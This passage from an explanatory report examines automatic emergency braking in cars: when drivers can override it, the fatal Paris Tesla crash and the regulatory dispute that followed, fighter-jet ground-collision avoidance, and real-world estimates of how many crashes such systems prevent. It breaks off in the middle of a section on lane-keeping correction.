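The two steering thresholds probably matter at different speeds. In the earlier example of a swerve at 100 km/h with a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s², the front wheels need to turn only about 1.5 degrees, or perhaps 15 to 25 degrees at the steering wheel, before allowing for tyre slip. A driver could steer around an obstacle at that speed without reaching the 50-degree threshold, and would have to turn the wheel quickly to meet the other one. In town, the same sideways move takes much more steering, so the angle threshold is easier to reach.

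If the driver does none of these things and the car is travelling below 50 km/h, AEB keeps braking until the car stops. However, the owner's manual describes AEB as a way to make an impact less severe and warns that it is not a way to avoid collisions. The manual also tells owners to expect some unnecessary or mistaken alerts, and BEA-TT notes that the driver is responsible for reacting properly even to those.

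### What the rules say about interruption

UN Regulation 152 governs AEB in passenger cars in Europe and in other countries that apply it. The 2020 text, reproduced by MarkLines, lets the driver override the system at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or an accelerator kick-down (pressing the pedal to the floor). Tesla (2025), in a letter to BEA-TT, quotes more detailed clauses, under which the driver must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any "positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency is enough, and even operating the direction indicator can count. The carmaker gives a list of these actions to the technical service that tests the car for approval.

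The car measures pedal travel, which doesn't show whether the driver is aware of the situation. A driver who has seen a way out and one who has confused the pedals may both press the accelerator to the floor.

The American standard, FMVSS 127, also forbids carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to disable AEB, but it allows a control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, to disable AEB as a side effect. Under a proposal in *UN R152* (2026), from the UN's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA), a driver would have to take at least two deliberate actions to switch off stability control if doing so also switched off AEB.

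### The crash in Paris

BEA-TT's *Paris 13th* summarises the crash that led to the argument over these rules. On a December evening, an off-duty taxi driver was driving his family through the city with no driving automation engaged. He had just passed pedestrians at a little under 20 km/h when AEB braked, though investigators could identify no obstacle. He pressed hard on the accelerator, which cancelled the braking, and the car accelerated sharply. It killed a cyclist at 118 km/h and hit street furniture at 140 km/h, and a glass container exploded, injuring around twenty people.

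BEA-TT thinks the driver mistook AEB for regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator. He pressed the accelerator harder to compensate, then panicked and kept his foot on it, believing he was braking. The only warning came with the braking itself. One passenger heard a short beep, but the driver did not notice any warning.

This is a reconstruction, and the driver says he pressed the brake pedal and it would not move. BEA-TT considered an electrical fault that could have exaggerated the accelerator reading, but found it improbable because it would not explain how the recorded pedal positions varied. The log had gaps, so that argument is not conclusive. Street camera footage is stronger evidence for pedal error, because it shows the brake lights coming on with AEB, then going out and staying out for the next four seconds.

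The intervention was false, so the override did what carmakers provide it for, and the harm came from what the driver did next. But BEA-TT argued that without the override the car would have stopped, and the driver would not have lost track of what the car was doing. It recommended that Tesla stop the accelerator from cancelling AEB, and that France ask the UN to remove any power the driver has to interrupt the braking.

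BEA-TT gives two main reasons. First, a driver needs about a second to notice a danger, decide and act, so AEB will normally react before the driver does. Second, AEB is supposed to act only when the car is about to hit something, and accelerating is an odd response to that, whereas steering or braking is at least an attempt to avoid the collision. Kopetz's overtaking driver, who can escape only by accelerating, is a counterexample to the second reason.

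Tesla rejected the recommendation. In its letter, the company argues that a driver who could not cancel a false intervention could not protect the car from the traffic behind, and that above 70 km/h a rear-end collision could injure or kill people. It adds that Regulation 152 does not currently permit the change. DGEC (2025), the French directorate responsible for vehicle regulation, also wants to keep the override, because it does not think AEB should be able to stop a driver from consciously controlling the car. But it agrees that the accelerator press in Paris should not have cancelled the braking, since the driver did not know that AEB was acting. It proposes more precise criteria for awareness, and wants the driver to be aware of both the emergency and the braking.

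Much of this disagreement seems to be about speed. At 20 km/h, a car braking at 9 m/s² stops in less than two metres, so a driver who couldn't override a false intervention would usually suffer only a jolt. At 100 km/h, the same braking lasts three seconds and covers 43 metres, with faster traffic behind. BEA-TT's case is therefore strongest in town and Tesla's on the motorway. Blocking the accelerator override only at low speed would address most of both sides' concerns, although neither proposes it. It would still occasionally cause trouble, for example for a driver trapped on a level crossing who needs to push through a barrier.

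Timing could also help distinguish a considered override from a confused one. AEB in the Paris car stopped braking after 0.29 seconds, well short of the one second that BEA-TT allows for a conscious reaction. Tesla already ignores a release of the brake pedal in the first half second. A similar delay for the accelerator would have kept the brakes on a little longer in Paris, but the driver might well have kept pressing the pedal. The delay would also hold back a driver who was already accelerating out of danger.

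### How often each party is right

A simple inequality shows when an override does more good than harm. Let q be the share of overrides that cancel a false intervention. Let H_f be the average harm that a driver avoids by cancelling a false intervention, and H_c the average harm that results from cancelling a correct one. If the driver's input has no other effect, allowing the override reduces total harm when

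q × H_f > (1 − q) × H_c, or equivalently q > H_c/(H_f + H_c)

If cancelling a correct intervention is ten times as harmful as letting a false one continue, at least 91% of overrides must be right for the override to do more good than harm. Drivers may meet this threshold, because they are probably much more likely to override a false intervention than a correct one. Suppose that half of all interventions are false, and that drivers cancel 60% of the false ones and 2% of the correct ones. Then 97% of overrides are right. If drivers cancel 10% of the correct ones instead, the figure falls to 86%, which is too low.

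These percentages are invented, and there seem to be no published counts to replace them. Drivers who complain of phantom braking describe pressing the accelerator to stop it, but complaints can't show how often drivers do this.

The Finnish Crash Data Institute's *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026) provides some evidence on drivers wrongly overriding AEB. In 8 of the 75 crashes it examined from 2018 to 2023, active driver input prevented AEB from acting. AEB began braking in only 2 of the 75. These figures are a poor guide to how often overrides go wrong in general, because the data exclude crashes that AEB prevented or that drivers avoided by steering. Some of the eight drivers may also have been making a reasonable attempt to escape. Still, at about one in nine, these cases show that driver input regularly coincides with a missed intervention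 in fatal crashes.

Regulators are also working on a separate safeguard that detects when a driver has misapplied the accelerator and limits the resulting acceleration. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, calls it Accelerator Control for Pedal Error in its test protocol *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions*. It checks for only one human mistake, and could in principle work without changing the AEB override. But its current scope is narrow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada presented 14 real collisions caused by pedal error to a UN working group, and only a few would have triggered a system built to the existing UN requirements.

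France took the Paris case to the UN in September 2025 (UNECE, *Improving AEBS Reliability*, 2025) and said its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports about AEB. The carmakers' international association replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking, and questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h in a city. A new working group has until September 2028 to deliver a revised Regulation 152 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, 2026). Its terms of reference include studying whether cars can avoid false activations.

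### How a fighter jet settles the question

Auto GCAS, the system that pulls a fighter jet away from the ground, has three explicit priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. If a recovery manoeuvre might endanger an aircraft that is flying safely, or disrupt a deliberate low pass, the system should not intervene, even if it sometimes fails to prevent a crash as a result.

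In the general theory, the priorities are ordered differently. Hobbs and colleagues describe a checker as a function that takes the primary controller's desired command, u_des, and produces the actual command, u_act. Its first objective is to keep the system within its safety constraints, and its second is to keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. With a perfect monitor, the two orderings would rarely conflict. The order matters when the monitor is uncertain, because a checker that puts safety first will intervene while one that puts the pilot's freedom first will wait. Carmakers that delay AEB until the driver has almost no way to avoid a crash have made much the same choice as the designers of Auto GCAS, who put the pilot's freedom first.

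Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the altitude and then ordered him to pull up, and his instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

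The pilot can cancel such a manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. Having this override did no harm in the Arizona case, because the pilot was unconscious and could not press the switch. A disoriented pilot could press it by mistake, but the switch is not also a control for making the aircraft go faster. Drivers normally use a car's accelerator to speed up, so pressing it can mean "stop braking" or simply "go", as it apparently did in Paris.

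By the early 2020s the US Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten F-16 pilots. Its designers had some advantages over carmakers. The ground does not move, a digital map gives its height in advance, and a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into it. Drivers, by contrast, routinely pass close to obstacles. Fighter pilots also train on their aircraft, whereas the Paris driver told investigators he had received no training on his car and that Tesla offered none. Tesla considers its manual and online information sufficient.

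### Switching the checker off

A driver who finds a system irritating enough can turn it off. This is more serious than overriding it, because it also prevents later interventions that would have been correct. The best data on this come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose researchers check the settings of cars brought to dealerships for service rather than relying on what drivers remember or are willing to admit.

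In early observations at Honda dealerships, reported by ITS International, forward collision warning was on in all but one of 184 vehicles, while lane departure warning was on in a third. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes a later study of 983 vehicles of several makes, and its *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports the newest observations, which cover nearly 2,400 vehicles.

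| Observations | Front crash prevention on | Lane system on |
|---|---|---|
| Honda dealerships, 184 vehicles | All but one | About a third |
| Several makes, 983 vehicles | 93% | 51% |
| Several makes, nearly 2,400 vehicles | 94% | 87% |

In the two larger studies reported by Carrier Management (2024), a car counts as having front crash prevention on if either the collision warning or AEB was on. That share has barely changed and had little room to rise, while the share of cars with lane systems on has changed a great deal. Slides by Wakeman (2025) show that the lane figures also vary widely around the average, from 21% to 77% of cars in the earlier study and from 56% to 99% in the newer one.

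The original gap between braking and lane systems probably reflects how often each disagrees with the driver. Many drivers never see AEB act, but a lane warning can sound several times on one trip. Most lane systems rely on the direction indicator to tell whether a driver means to change lane, and ITS International notes that many people do not signal consistently. These systems therefore treat an unsignalled lane change as a mistake, when the driver usually intended it. The type of alert mattered too. In the 983-vehicle study, owners kept lane warnings on in 54% of cars that used vibration and 46% of those that used sound.

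Part of the later rise may be because the systems became harder to switch off. eDriving's *Drivers are aware of benefits of crash avoidance systems* reports that lane systems were more likely to be on if switching them off required a settings menu instead of a button. Only one of the models in the earlier study worked that way, compared with just over half of the vehicles in the newer one. Aimee Cox, who led the newer study, told Collision Repair Mag that the new designs are "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". The observations cannot separate those two causes, but they show that most owners accept more than a warning, since 76% of the cars with lane departure prevention had the steering or braking function on and another 11% had only the warning on.

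Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) looked at systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*. This is sensible, because a system that switches itself back on at every start would usually be found on even if its owner disliked it. The sample is still narrow, covering model years 2017 to 2023 from six manufacturers at branded dealerships around Washington, DC, and people who take their cars to a dealer may differ from those who don't. Some owners may also leave a system on because they have never found the setting.

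### Do protected drivers take more risks?

A driver who trusts AEB might follow more closely or look away from the road for longer. This would reduce the benefit of the checker and undermine the assumption that the human is a competent complex controller who only occasionally needs help.

The Paris driver told investigators that he steered towards some bollards partly because he hoped AEB would brake for them. But AEB in his car was unavailable for eight seconds after the override, and he turned about five seconds into that period. Although a desperate decision in a runaway car is weak evidence about ordinary driving, it illustrates how hard it is for drivers to know what they can rely on. BEA-TT concluded that a Tesla driver cannot know how well AEB performs, because the manual gives a speed range but no detection distances or rates.

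To measure adaptation properly, researchers need to record the same people with and without the system. Around 2010 the University of Michigan did this with forward and lane warnings. It lent cars to about a hundred drivers for roughly six weeks each and kept the warnings off at first. Once the warnings were on, drivers spent slightly more time close behind the vehicle in front, as the theory of risk-taking predicts, but they did not engage in distracting activities more often. The cars did not brake for the driver, however, and a few weeks may be too short for habits to form.

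NHTSA's year-long truck study included automatic braking but had no period without it for comparison. Its lack of relevant crashes still suggests that drivers may adapt only modestly to AEB, because someone who almost never needs it gets little practice in depending on it. A driver with adaptive cruise control or lane centring feels the system working on every trip and has far more opportunity to rely on it instead of paying attention.

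Crash rates can also help show whether drivers take more risks because they have AEB. If they took enough extra risk to cancel its benefit, their cars would have as many front-to-rear crashes as similar cars without it. Any fall in those crashes is therefore the benefit that remains after whatever adapting drivers had done by the time of the study. Front-to-rear crash rates would not reflect extra risk-taking that led to other kinds of crash, such as running off the road while looking at a phone.

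## How many crashes does automatic braking prevent?

Cars with automatic emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without it. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found a 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, is a group of eleven carmakers that share data with NHTSA, and the non-profit MITRE analyzes the data. The reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

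Nine of the carmakers supplied records of the features built into 98 million vehicles. MITRE used vehicle identification numbers to match these records to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. The braking estimate uses only about 583,000 vehicles that struck another from behind and 983,000 that were struck. It excludes crashes involving three or more vehicles.

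The nine carmakers, which do not include Tesla or Volvo, accounted for more than 80% of American car and light truck sales in 2023. To keep the makers anonymous, PARTS requires each vehicle class to include models from at least three of them. The 49% is therefore an average over many different systems, and some makes could be doing much better or worse.

### A crash that braking should not affect

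The main difficulty is that police reports don't show how far each car drove. Suppose that researchers have these invented counts:

| | Struck the vehicle ahead | Struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Cars without AEB | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

The cars without AEB struck five times as many vehicles as the cars with it, but there may be more of them on the road. A car's own AEB should not affect how often other drivers run into the back of it, so we can use the middle column to estimate how much each group drives in traffic. By that measure, the cars with AEB did 40% as much driving as the others. If AEB made no difference, we would expect them to have struck 80 vehicles, but they struck 40.

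Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure, and the crash they use as the yardstick is the control crash. The calculation is

odds ratio = (40/80) / (200/200) = 0.5

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio = 50%

With so few crashes, the estimate is very uncertain. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is √(1/40 + 1/80 + 1/200 + 1/200), or 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 67% for the reduction in crashes.

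PARTS also uses being struck from behind as its control crash, and has these counts:

| | Struck the vehicle ahead | Struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

The odds ratio here is 0.42, a reduction of 58%. Because the two groups differ in other ways, MITRE used logistic regression to adjust for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, road type, speed limit, state, vehicle type and model year, among other factors. This lowered the reduction to the published figure of 49%. Random error is now only about half a percentage point either way, so any serious error in the estimate must come from the method.

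Newer cars crash less for reasons unrelated to AEB, and few cars built after 2019 lack AEB, so there is little to compare the recent ones with. MITRE measured the trend from one model year to the next among cars without AEB from 2015 to 2019, assumed that it continued, and removed it from the later estimates. If the trend were a fall of 2% a year, for example, a 2022 car's odds ratio would rise from 0.45 to about 0.48 after this adjustment, and its estimated crash reduction would drop from 55% to 52%.

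The improvement from 46% to 52% depends on this assumption. By a rough calculation, an error of 4% a year in the assumed trend would erase the improvement. That would be a large error, but PARTS acknowledges that nobody can check the trend for years in which almost every car has AEB.

### Ways the estimate could be wrong

This method works only if AEB doesn't change a car's risk of being in a control crash. But a car that brakes hard and unexpectedly may be more likely to be hit from behind. Its control crashes would then overstate how much it is driven, making AEB look more effective than it is. In the invented example, a 10% rise in control crashes, from 80 to 88, would raise the apparent reduction from 50% to 55%.

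If s is the proportional rise in being struck, the correction is

true odds ratio = measured odds ratio × (1 + s)

With the PARTS ratio of 0.51, the true reduction would be 44% if AEB caused cars to be struck from behind 10% more often, and 39% if it caused them to be struck 20% more often. The extra crashes would also be a harm caused by AEB. The ratio would instead understate the reduction if AEB made cars less likely to be struck from behind, perhaps by starting to brake sooner and more smoothly than a startled driver would. If cars with AEB were struck 10% less often, the true reduction would be 54%.

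AEB in other people's cars is less of a problem because it reduces how often both groups get hit from behind. This effect cancels out as long as the two groups drive on the same roads in the same years.

Two other studies don't use control crashes. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* uses the mileage of individual vehicles, taken from onboard data and dealers' records, and PARTS regards the comparison as support for its usual method. IIHS studied pickup trucks in 25 states from 2017 to 2020 and counted crashes per registered vehicle. According to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*, those with AEB had 43% fewer rear-end crashes. Registration counts don't account for mileage, so this method has a different weakness from methods that use control crashes, but the result is similar.

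It is harder to correct for differences between drivers who buy AEB and those who don't. The control crash, being hit from behind, accounts for how much people drive but not how well. A careful driver who keeps a long gap hits fewer cars, but probably gets hit from behind about as often as other drivers. When AEB was an expensive option, careful drivers may have been more likely to buy it. If AEB buyers would have struck 10% fewer vehicles even without it, the reduction due to AEB would be about 43% rather than 49%.

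The adjustments only partly deal with this. Age and sex only roughly predict how someone drives, and police notes on distraction are unreliable. IIHS reported in August 2026 that police usually fail to record phone use in crash reports. Selection probably matters less for recent cars, since most people who bought a new car in 2021 to 2023 got AEB whether they were careful or not. Some bias could remain because these buyers are being compared with people who bought an older model without AEB.

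Another error makes AEB look slightly less effective than it is. The PARTS data show whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the driver had switched it off. IIHS found front crash prevention switched on in 94% of the cars it observed at dealerships. If the other 6% got no benefit, an average crash reduction of 49% would imply a reduction of about 52% for the cars with it on.

### Crashes that the police never hear about

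Drivers often don't report minor collisions, which can make the estimate too low or too high. If AEB prevents a bump at walking pace that nobody would have reported, the study doesn't count the benefit. But if AEB turns a serious collision into a scratched bumper and nobody reports it, the study counts the crash as avoided. The 49% is a fall in police-reported crashes, and it includes some crashes that AEB made milder but didn't prevent.

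Insurance claims include many of these smaller crashes. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, studied six bundles of driver aids on Mazda cars. CollisionWeek reported in March 2026 that the bundles cut claims by up to 39%. Roads & Bridges' *Which Driver Assistance Features Are Actually Reducing Crashes?* reports that front AEB with pedestrian detection and rear AEB, which brakes a reversing car, had some of the strongest effects. However, the study can't cleanly separate the effect of one feature from another. The Truth About Cars' *Auto Insurance Institute Claims More Tech Means More Safety* points out that the larger bundles came on newer cars and included improved versions of the older features.

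The average cost of a claim went up. HLDI attributes this partly to the price of replacing sensors and partly to a drop in the number of small claims, which can raise the average even if no crash becomes worse. Suppose there are 100 claims, 60 for $2,000 and 40 for $10,000, with an average of $5,200. If AEB removes 39 of the small ones, the average rises to about $7,250, while the total falls from $520,000 to $442,000.

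Insurance data generally show smaller reductions than police data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) cites research in which some driver aids cut injury liability claims by up to 24%. These claims come from every kind of crash, including many that AEB isn't designed to prevent, so we would expect a smaller percentage even if AEB halves front-to-rear crashes.

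### Warning and braking

Every car with AEB in the PARTS data also has forward collision warning, so the 49% is the effect of the two together. Drivers avoided some of those crashes by braking in response to the warning.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), an earlier study, could still separate them, because enough cars then had only the warning. Carscoops gives its results:

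| | Fall in front-to-rear crashes | Fall in front-to-rear crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 16% | 19% |
| Warning and AEB | 49% | 53% |

Braking prevents more crashes than the warning does. Of every 100 crashes that would happen without either system, 84 remain with the warning alone and 51 with both. Adding AEB to a car that already warns its driver therefore prevents 33 of the remaining 84, or about 39%, rather than the 33% found by subtracting one row from the other. This assumes that the warnings are equally good in both groups of cars and that similar people drive them. The first assumption may not be quite right, because carmakers may have fitted better sensors to the cars that could also brake.

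This result is encouraging for a Simplex checker. Most of the benefit comes from cars that can brake without the driver, who is the complex controller here. This suggests that a warning alone is not enough, because many drivers don't respond to it or respond too late or too weakly.

### From a percentage to a number of crashes

The first IIHS study to use police-reported crashes found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by about 40%, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Automatic Braking Reduces Rear-End Crashes 40%* (2016). IIHS calculated that AEB on every vehicle would have prevented at least 700,000 police-reported rear-end crashes in the United States in 2013, or 13% of all police-reported crashes. Scaling the 700,000 figure up to match the PARTS estimate gives about 860,000.

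The actual number is much smaller because most cars on the road are too old to have AEB. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) cites an HLDI estimate that more than 28% of American vehicles have had it since 2023. If those vehicles are driven as much as the rest, AEB prevents about 14% of front-to-rear crashes across the whole fleet. IIHS expects nearly every vehicle to have it in 2045.

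The same IIHS study looks at a situation that is unusually demanding for a following driver. Red-light cameras reduce dangerous side-on crashes at junctions, but they also lead some drivers to brake suddenly to avoid a fine, and the cars behind run into them. The researchers combined 35 earlier studies of cameras with police reports from 19 states, and estimated how the effect of a camera changes as AEB spreads:

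| Share of vehicles with AEB | Rise in rear-end crashes with a camera | Fall in all crashes with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 7% |
| About 28% | 19% | 8% |
| All | 14% | Nearly 10% |

Universal AEB would thus remove about a third of the rise in rear-end crashes that comes with a camera. These are projections from a statistical model, and nobody has yet observed a junction where every car has AEB. The effect looks weaker than the PARTS estimate, but IIHS estimates how AEB changes the effect of a camera, while PARTS estimates how much AEB reduces front-to-rear crashes in general.

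### Crashes avoided and crashes made milder

A checker that brakes too late to prevent a collision can still reduce the damage. To check for this effect, MITRE repeated its analysis for crashes with different levels of injury. The table applies the results of PARTS's injury study to 1,000 front-to-rear crashes by cars without AEB.

| Worst injury in the crash | Without AEB | With AEB | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
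|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 1,000 | 509 | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) |
| "Moderate or worse" | 81 | 36 | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) |
| Fatal or serious | 10 | 6 | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |

If AEB prevented the same share of crashes at every level of injury, 41 of the 81 crashes in the second row would remain, but the actual figure is 36. The other five might be crashes that AEB prevented, or crashes that still happened but caused lighter injuries or none. The data can't be used to separate the two, and PARTS reports a combined effect. The injury levels are also rough, because police officers judge them at the scene. In nearly 90% of the "moderate or worse" crashes, police classed the worst injury as minor.

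*Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, PARTS's web page about the study, gives a larger number, "up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes". This appears to be the 58.5% estimate for the newest cars, from 2021 to 2023, rounded up. The estimate for cars from 2015 to 2017 is 49.1%. The full report is inconsistent about this improvement. Its results section finds that the difference between model years is not statistically significant, but its discussion calls the gain significant. For crashes of all severities, effectiveness rises from 44% to 53% in the summary, but from 45.5% to 51.6% in the results section. These problems cast little doubt on the overall benefit.

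PARTS suggests that the reduction in fatal and serious crashes is smaller because many of them involve very high speeds, impaired drivers or other circumstances that AEB cannot handle. The earlier example shows the effect of high speed. The car that braked late from 100 km/h still hit the obstacle at 71 km/h, which can easily cause a serious injury.

The study's injury categories also hide some of the benefit. The study counts fatal and serious injuries together, so if AEB turns a death into a broken leg, the estimate doesn't improve.

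### Deaths

Evidence on deaths alone is limited. MITRE tried to analyse fatal crashes separately, but there were too few, and the statistical model gave unstable results. PARTS cites earlier research suggesting that the control-crash method may not work for fatal crashes. It plans to use the national register of fatal crashes with a different measure of exposure.

The Finnish study of fatal crashes can't show whether AEB reduces deaths, because it leaves out the crashes that AEB prevented. AEB probably does reduce them, since it cuts fatal and serious crashes by about 42%. But fewer than one in 100 of the front-to-rear crashes in the PARTS data was fatal or serious, so even a large percentage fall in deaths would be a fall from a small number. Many road deaths occur in other kinds of crash, where AEB may do much less.

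### Where braking helps less

PARTS found AEB less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on wet roads and on bends. Most of this fits the earlier account of sensor error. A wet road also lengthens the stopping distance, so a system that times its braking for a dry road will brake too late. AEB also helped less with older drivers, male drivers and fleet vehicles. MITRE tested these factors one at a time, so one factor's apparent effect may be due to another. For instance, AEB may appear to help men less because they drive more pickups. PARTS's later report, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), examines how performance varies with the driver, the road and the surroundings.

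AEB was less effective on roads with speed limits below 35 mph, and least effective below 25 mph, even though the earlier stopping-distance calculations imply that it should work best at low speed. The speed limit is a poor guide to how fast the cars were approaching each other, because many collisions on fast roads happen in slow queues, which are close to the ideal case for AEB. Slow roads also have more junctions, where PARTS again found a smaller effect. These explanations are plausible but untested.

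Heavier vehicles benefit less. PARTS estimates that effectiveness rises by about 4% for every 1,000-pound decrease in a vehicle's fully loaded weight. Heavy-duty pickups showed no statistically significant benefit, and MITRE left them out of the weight calculation so that they would not dominate it. Weight may not be the direct cause, since pickups also differ from cars in their brakes, height and use. The IIHS figure of 43% for pickups overall shows that AEB can still work well on many of them.

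The PARTS data cover only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so they exclude heavy trucks. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS told F&I Magazine that AEB is reducing crashes for large trucks as well as for cars and pickups. NHTSA's field study can't be used to measure that reduction, because its truck drivers had no relevant crashes. Automatic braking is harder for trucks because they take longer to stop. From 90 km/h, a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 63 metres, while a car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs 35. The truck's system therefore has to act much sooner, when the prediction is less certain. But a loaded truck can't swerve as sharply as a car, so its driver runs out of alternatives earlier and there is less reason for the system to wait.

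AEB was less effective when the vehicle in front was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. These crashes are fairly rare, and PARTS warns that small samples may have influenced the result.

### Pedestrians

AEB that can detect pedestrians has a much smaller measured effect. PARTS estimates that it reduces crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%. The injury study gives similar results at each level:

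| Worst injury | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2 |
| "Moderate or worse" | 7.9% | 2.1–13.3 |
| Fatal or serious | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8 |

There is good reason to expect automatic braking to prevent a smaller share of pedestrian crashes than of crashes with other cars. A pedestrian can step into the road well inside the stopping distance, and pedestrians are harder to detect in the dark, when most American pedestrian deaths occur. PARTS found no difference between day and night, but its data include only about 4,200 pedestrian crashes by cars with the system, which it says may be too few to detect one. Its result is therefore weak evidence that pedestrian detection works as well at night.

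The 9% reduction is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because it depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. The raw counts are 4,168 pedestrian crashes and 290,485 control crashes for cars with the system, and 12,883 and 660,072 for cars without it. These give an odds ratio of 0.74, a reduction of 26%, and the adjustments remove about two-thirds of that reduction. The adjustments raise the odds ratio for collisions with other vehicles by about a fifth too, but the reduction in those collisions is still large afterward.

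If both adjusted ratios should be 10% higher, either because the adjustments are slightly too weak or because cars with AEB get hit from behind more often, the front-to-rear reduction would fall from 49% to 44% and the pedestrian reduction would disappear. An equal error in the other direction would double the pedestrian reduction to about 18%. So far, the road data support only the conclusion that pedestrian AEB probably helps and that its average effect on the cars studied was modest. Those cars date from 2023 or earlier, and later cars that must meet NHTSA's requirement to avoid pedestrians in dark test conditions could do better.

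### What track tests add

On a test track, engineers know how fast the car was going and whether it touched the target. IIHS now tests AEB at 31, 37 and 43 mph, with both cars and motorcycles as targets. Guessing Headlights' *New Tech Is Stopping Crashes Before They Start* reports that 22 of the 30 vehicles in the latest round, published in February 2025, earned a rating of good or acceptable. In the first round, in April 2024, only three of ten small SUVs did. The two rounds covered different vehicles, so the change overstates how much any one model improved, but the latest results show that many cars on sale can handle these speeds.

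The speeds cover the range in which late braking stops being enough. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier 100 km/h example, with no delay in the brakes.

| Test speed | Distance needed to stop | Last point at which a driver could steer clear | Impact speed if the system waits for that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 10.7 m | 10.5 m | 7 km/h |
| 37 mph (60 km/h) | 15.2 m | 12.5 m | 25 km/h |
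| 43 mph (69 km/h) | 20.5 m | 14.5 m | 37 km/h |

At 31 mph, a system can wait until the driver has almost no chance left to steer around the target and still brake almost to a stop before impact. To avoid hitting the target at 43 mph, it must brake while an alert driver could still steer around it. Carmakers who want a good rating therefore have a reason to make their systems take over early, as a true Simplex checker would, rather than wait until the driver can no longer avoid the crash.

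Motorcycles make the conflict worse. They are harder to detect, and they are narrow, so a driver needs less room to get past. If the driver has to move sideways only 1.5 metres instead of 2, a car travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) that doesn't brake until the last chance to steer clear will hit the motorcycle at 43 km/h instead of 37. The consequences are also worse because riders have little protection in a crash, as IIHS noted in a release carried by Automotive Fleet.

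AEB performance on the test track seems to predict performance on the road, but only loosely. MITRE compared the PARTS crash data with results from NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which includes a test in which a car doing 45 mph approaches another doing 20 mph. Models that failed the test had less effective AEB on the road. But models with no test result did better than average, and PARTS advises caution because results may be missing for many reasons. A track test also can't show whether a car brakes for shadows and overpasses in ordinary traffic, and a maker could in principle improve its score by making the system brake more readily.

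Most of these tests and estimates concern a vehicle moving in the same direction or stopped in the lane ahead. Crossing traffic is harder because it enters the car's path from the side and may do so very late. Automotive Fleet reports that AAA tested four 2026 models at intersections. AEB prevented the collisions in the standardised scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

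## Why does lane-keeping correction show smaller benefits?

Cars that warn of a lane departure and steer back into the lane have about 5% fewer single-vehicle road departures than cars with neither feature. AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes by 49%. Both figures come from PARTS, which used the same police reports and the same control crash. Road departures kill far more people than rear-end crashes do, so even a small reduction matters. They accounted for 34% of American crash deaths in 2019, according to *Categorizing Road Departure Residual Crashes for a Simulated Lane-Keep-Assist (LKA) System*. Some of the gap between 5% and 49% probably comes from how researchers count the crashes, but steering is also a harder emergency action than braking.

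### From a painted line to a push on the wheel

Software finds the painted lines in a camera image, fits a curve to each, and estimates two quantities: the distance y from the car to the nearest line, and the small angle between the car's heading and the lane. Multiplying the car's speed by the sine of that angle gives the drift speed u. The time to lane crossing is then

t = y/u

A car 0.5 metres from the line and drifting towards it at 0.3 m/s will reach it in about 1.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, that drift is an angle of only 0.6 degrees. If the software misjudges the angle by up to 0.2 degrees, it could estimate anywhere from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds.

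The system acts when the time or distance to the lane marking falls below a threshold and the driver has not signalled. A lane departure warning makes a sound or vibrates the wheel or seat, and leaves the steering to the driver. Lane-keeping correction turns the car back by adding a light torque through the power steering or braking the wheels on one side. If the car is drifting sideways at speed u and the correction accelerates it in the opposite direction at a rate a, the car moves another u²/2a before the drift stops, by the same formula that gives stopping distance.

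Suppose that a gentle correction provides 0.5 m/s² and begins 0.5 metres from the line, on a straight road at 100 km/h.

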